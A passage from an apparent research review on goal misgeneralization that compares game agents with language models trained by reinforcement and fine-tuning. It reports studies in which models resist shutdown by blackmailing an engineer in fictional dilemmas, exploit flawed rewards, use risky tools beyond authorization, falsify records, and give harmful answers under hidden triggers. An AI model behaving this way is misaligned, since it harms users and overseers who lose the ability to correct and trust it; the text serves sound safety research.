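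Similarly, agents in Cheese on a Dish trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels misgeneralized at 200 million steps and gradually stopped with further training. But the agents that Brown and Young trained in two stages often kept their earlier preferences, because the second stage didn't discourage them. The proxy seems more likely to disappear when continued training penalizes it, but these experiments only measure behaviour, so they can't show whether the network has lost what produced it.

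Research on supervised learning, in which networks learn from labelled examples, gives reason to doubt that the proxy is gone. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network, can leave the network relying on a misleading feature. They blended the weights of two networks in small steps and checked whether the error stayed low along the way. If it does not, the two networks rely on different mechanisms. They used this idea to design a form of fine-tuning that deliberately changes the mechanism, and tested it on several artificial datasets.

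A researcher could make the same comparison with a CoinRun agent before and after retraining. Both versions should do well on levels where the coin is at the end, so the researcher could blend their weights and test the intermediate networks on those levels. If performance collapsed halfway between the two versions, retraining probably changed how the agent plays.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examined what happens to earlier learning during fine-tuning. A network fine-tuned with a small learning rate on data containing a misleading cue seemed to lose some of its ability at the original task. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability and reduced performance on the new task. The researchers describe these neurons as a "wrapper" around capabilities that were still present. They also found that a network could learn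 to perform well without the misleading cue if the cue was very reliable but not perfect during fine-tuning. This resembles the effect of a few random coins.

Retraining might similarly add a small wrapper that makes an agent fetch coins while leaving the "go right" mechanism intact. But the ability to run right would be weaker evidence of this than the goal of running right, because any good CoinRun player needs to run right much of the time. A better test would be to remove small groups of neurons from a retrained agent and run it on levels where the coin has been moved. If the agent went back to running competently past the coin, the old proxy would still be recoverable. If it only played badly, the removed neurons may have been necessary for playing the game at all. Removing neurons in the same way from an agent trained from scratch with randomly placed coins in every level would show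 how often "go right" appears in a network that never had reason to learn it as a proxy.

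## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The CoinRun and maze agents started from random weights and learned everything from one reward. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on a huge body of text, which has taught it to continue almost any document, including stories about AI systems that behave well or badly. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring out a pattern of behaviour the model already had or create a new one.

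Many of the language model studies are also not clear examples of goal misgeneralization. Some used flawed rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and others used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers without a reward. Such experiments can still show whether behaviour learned in one context persists in others.

### When the correct answer is always A

One experiment closely resembles CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always as option A. The models received a reward only for choosing the correct option in the required format. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with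 the correct answers in random positions, and compared them with models trained on the same questions with the options shuffled.

The small model Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right. After training with shuffled options, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, even though always choosing A would also have earned them full reward. A model that already answers nearly every training question correctly has little reward left to gain from a shortcut. That can't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B was also good at these problems.

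The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers could check whether they had lost the ability to do the mathematics. In one example, a model correctly worked out a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then chose A. Another language model judged the reasoning of Qwen2.5 3B and found that it reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option on 66% of the questions, compared with 6% after training with shuffled options. A model that always chose A would get about 75% of the questions wrong, so 66% is close to the maximum for such a model. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both measures suggest the model had kept much of its skill and was choosing by position, which fits goal misgeneralization.

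It also resembles the CoinRun agent's actor and critic, which learned different proxies within one network. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would often have predicted the wrong answer.

### The position rule in other subjects

Mishra and colleagues also gave the models 50 questions on biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management. The Qwen2.5 1.5B models trained with the answer at A chose A for 72–80% of them, compared with 24–32% for those trained with shuffled options. In another test, the model had to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. The biased 1.5B model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B.

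The career question changed the subject, the number of options and the answer format, and the 1.5B model still usually chose A. This is the best evidence from a language model that one proxy can persist across several changes. Position was probably not the only influence. One run of Qwen2.5 3B chose A for 82% of the questions on other subjects, but the 3B model chose the harmful option A in only 26% of samples. A model that followed position alone would have chosen A every time. These choices look more like those of an agent that adds up several cues, so that sufficiently objectionable content outweighs position. This reading is tentative because there was only one career question.

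The researchers then retrained the biased models for 200 steps on mathematics questions with shuffled options. A was the correct option in about a quarter of these questions, so only the other three quarters distinguished choosing A from choosing the correct answer. In mathematics, the share of correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice fell from 66% to under 1% for Qwen2.5 3B. Outside mathematics, two of the three 1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of the questions, and two runs of Llama 3.2 3B did so for 76% and 72%.

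This is close to the experiment needed to tell whether retraining removed a proxy or only confined it to other subjects, because the retraining varied the correct answer's position in only one subject. Mishra and colleagues report that a preference for A could persist in other subjects even after accuracy in mathematics had recovered, which fits a confined proxy. The 1.5B model is a less clear example, since in mathematics it still often chose the wrong answer after reasoning correctly. The retraining was also short, and a rate of 76% measured on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

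The experiment doesn't show how much variety would have prevented the proxy from forming. For a closer comparison with CoinRun's 2%, researchers could shuffle the options in a small share of the mathematics questions from the start, then test the model on other subjects and answer formats, separately and together.

### Training that selects a policy

Reinforcement learning can also leave a model's policies unchanged and alter only how often it uses each one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe a model that answers prompt x with response y by mixing several fixed policies:

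π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), where wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ)

Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training prompts and J = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ the average reward of the whole mixture. If training adjusts the numbers ηᵢ to increase J, they change at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − J)

A policy that earns more than the average therefore gains weight relative to one that earns less, and eventually only the policies with the highest training reward remain. Their behaviour on other prompts doesn't appear in the equation. If two policies i and j tie for the highest reward r*, the ratio of their weights changes according to

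d/dt ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − J)

The goal that starts with more weight extends its lead for as long as the mixture earns less than r*. In this idealized model, the network's existing tendencies break ties between goals.

Barzdukas and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, two policies, each of which it followed about half the time. The first, called Alice, answered questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labelled "Distribution: B". The second, called Bob, did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on identical questions labelled B. The model could still answer the questions labelled B, but it refused them because it now always responded as Alice.

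In another version, the labels were years. A model trained on tasks from 2025 performed poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on tasks from 2026 did not improve its performance on those from 2027.

In these equations, a small share of varied training works only if a policy that answers both kinds of question has some weight to begin with. Suppose that 2% of the training questions have label B, and that Alice and Bob are equally accurate on the questions they answer. Alice then earns 49 times as much reward as Bob and still wins, so the model still refuses questions labelled B. A third policy that answered both kinds of question would earn slightly more than Alice and, given some initial weight, would eventually replace her. Real training can also change the policies themselves, which the equations leave out. The CoinRun agents presumably learned to fetch the coin this way,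 since they started with no useful policies.

### Safe in chat but not in other tasks

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately made their model's behaviour depend on context, but such dependence can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) discuss an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline. The models learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards, and then misbehaved in other ways too. Safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts reduced misaligned behaviour to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

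The safety training is more relevant here than the original exploits because it corrected the models' behaviour in the kind of situation it covered, but much of the misbehaviour remained in another kind.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that it is less likely to learn to behave badly in general. The method reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%.

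Exploits can also spread between tasks of the same general kind. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned shortcuts under a flawed reward also used them on harder programming problems, though less often. Cheating successfully is also harder on those problems, so the lower rate may not reflect a weaker tendency to cheat.

Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, in all their own experiments. They started from the finding that models trained to write insecure code may also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and tested several remedies for this. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to ordinary prompts and to prompts that resembled the harmful training data.

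| Model and remedy | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling the harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code mixed with 80% harmless chats | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, training requests that gave an educational reason for the insecure code | near zero | 7.1% |

In the first two rows, the only cue was an instruction to answer with a Python string. Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. In earlier tests with coding-style prompts, GPT-4o had given misaligned answers about 65% of the time without any remedy, so a rate of 0.41% means that most of the misalignment was gone.

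The 80% share of harmless data isn't comparable to CoinRun's 2% share of randomly placed coins, because ordinary chats seldom resemble the coding tasks. Few of them would therefore have penalized the bad behaviour where it occurred.

Another mixture came closer to varying a single feature. All its examples were recipes, and a recipe contained a poisonous ingredient only if it was for fish. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

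Some of the cues seemed to depend more on wording than on meaning. In one inoculation experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples that matched Hitler's biography, with a prompt to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The model seldom claimed to be Hitler when tested without a system prompt, but almost always did when given the training prompt. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also often triggered the persona. The results varied greatly between training runs. With a prompt to be funny when role-playing, models from some runs never claimed to be Hitler, while models from others did so 90% of the time.

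A trigger that works even when its meaning is reversed resembles a local habit, but the behaviour it sets off is much broader. In the experiments on insecure code, the triggered models gave harmful advice, supported extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to code.

These supervised experiments may overstate how much misalignment reinforcement learning would cause. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the original training prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. The same change did not reduce misalignment in Qwen3-32B. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

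### Training close to the test and far from it

Anthropic's Claude 4 models showed a gap between chat and agentic tasks. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and in fictional dilemmas they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misaligned behaviour in the test dilemmas only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also discussed the assistant's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

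However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Examples less similar to the test transferred better. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. With 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data, the model did about as well on the test dilemmas as with 85 million tokens of data resembling the test. It also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an audit. But the transfer also depended on the quality of the advice, so using different examples would probably not have been enough on its own. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution,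 a document describing how Claude should behave, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for most of these comparisons, though they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also tested variety directly in reinforcement learning by adding more varied system prompts and descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chats containing harmful requests. With these additions, the model improved somewhat faster on the agentic dilemmas, even though the training still included no agentic tasks. The additions varied the setting but not the requests, so developers may not need to anticipate the exact situation in which a model would misbehave.

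Still, the models' good behaviour depended on apparently irrelevant features. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement about Anthropic's experience rather than the result of one experiment, and a few methods could still transfer unusually well.

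Results from training on documents about AI behaviour are similarly mixed. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well with one trained on documents about AI systems choosing badly. The two models differed as expected on questions close to the documents, but showed no consistent difference in more realistic chat and agentic tests. The two studies used different documents, and OpenAI followed its documents with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. The benefits may therefore depend on later training that supports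 them.

### Changing many features at once

The most extensive test of several features at once comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features independently in 11 scenarios and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. The features included whether the AI faced replacement, whether humans would review its actions, and the date. The researchers estimated the odds of behaviour that humans would disapprove of as

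odds = e^(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, c₁ to c₁₂ are their estimated effects, and b sets the starting rate for a given model and scenario. Each feature thus multiplies the odds. If the starting rate is 1% and two features each double the odds, the predicted rate with both is about 4%.

Half of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent deciding whether misbehaviour would serve its goals. The strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. This is some evidence against a single hidden goal, such as avoiding replacement, that guides a model however a prompt is worded. But the non-strategic features included explicit instructions not to misbehave, and an agent with a stable goal of following instructions should respond to those too.

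The formula has no terms for particular combinations of features, so it can't show whether two changes together affect behavior differently from what their separate effects would suggest. Such a difference would be a sign of local habits. Järviniemi and colleagues published their transcripts, so others could check for it.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, instead tested seven publicly downloadable models with comparisons that changed one condition and kept the rest fixed or matched. When an authorized tool failed permanently instead of temporarily, use of a risky tool rose in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario. Suggesting how to report the facts raised the average rate of false records from 1.2% to 24.8%. Raising the stakes had no consistent effect. The models could largely do the tasks properly under reference conditions, so a lack of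 skill does not explain these changes. Qi and colleagues conclude that a rate of misbehaviour applies to a model under a particular condition.

The model's behaviour could change with the condition because its options change, even if its goal stays the same. For example, a model that always tries to finish its task could use the safe tool while that tool works and the risky tool once the safe one fails.

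### Where the comparison with game agents breaks down

Context-dependent goals fit the language model results better than a single proxy or a collection of local habits. The models often stayed competent, misbehaved in broadly similar ways when a cue was present, and behaved well without it. The main exception is that small models kept following the rule of choosing A in new subjects, much as they would if they pursued a single proxy. The best evidence for habits is that some triggers worked despite having an opposite meaning.

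However, context-dependent behavior may be weaker evidence of multiple goals in a language model than in a mouse in a maze, because a prompt can legitimately give the model a new task or character, while nothing in the maze signals that the mouse should stop seeking cheese. A model that always did what its prompt seemed to call for would appear to have different goals in different contexts while following a single rule. To show that a model has several goals of its own, researchers would need to test it with cues that should not affect its task, such as the name of the AI or the position of an answer.

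Pretraining also affects how a model resolves ambiguity in later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values depending on which description of intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept preferences from earlier training, but only for a handful of colours and shapes, and the researchers knew the agents' full training history. A language model's pretraining covers too much text for anyone to list the goals it might make more likely.

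There is also no complete list of the prompts on which a language model might fail, whereas a maze has a limited number of squares where the cheese can be. Many prompts have no agreed best response from which to calculate regret.
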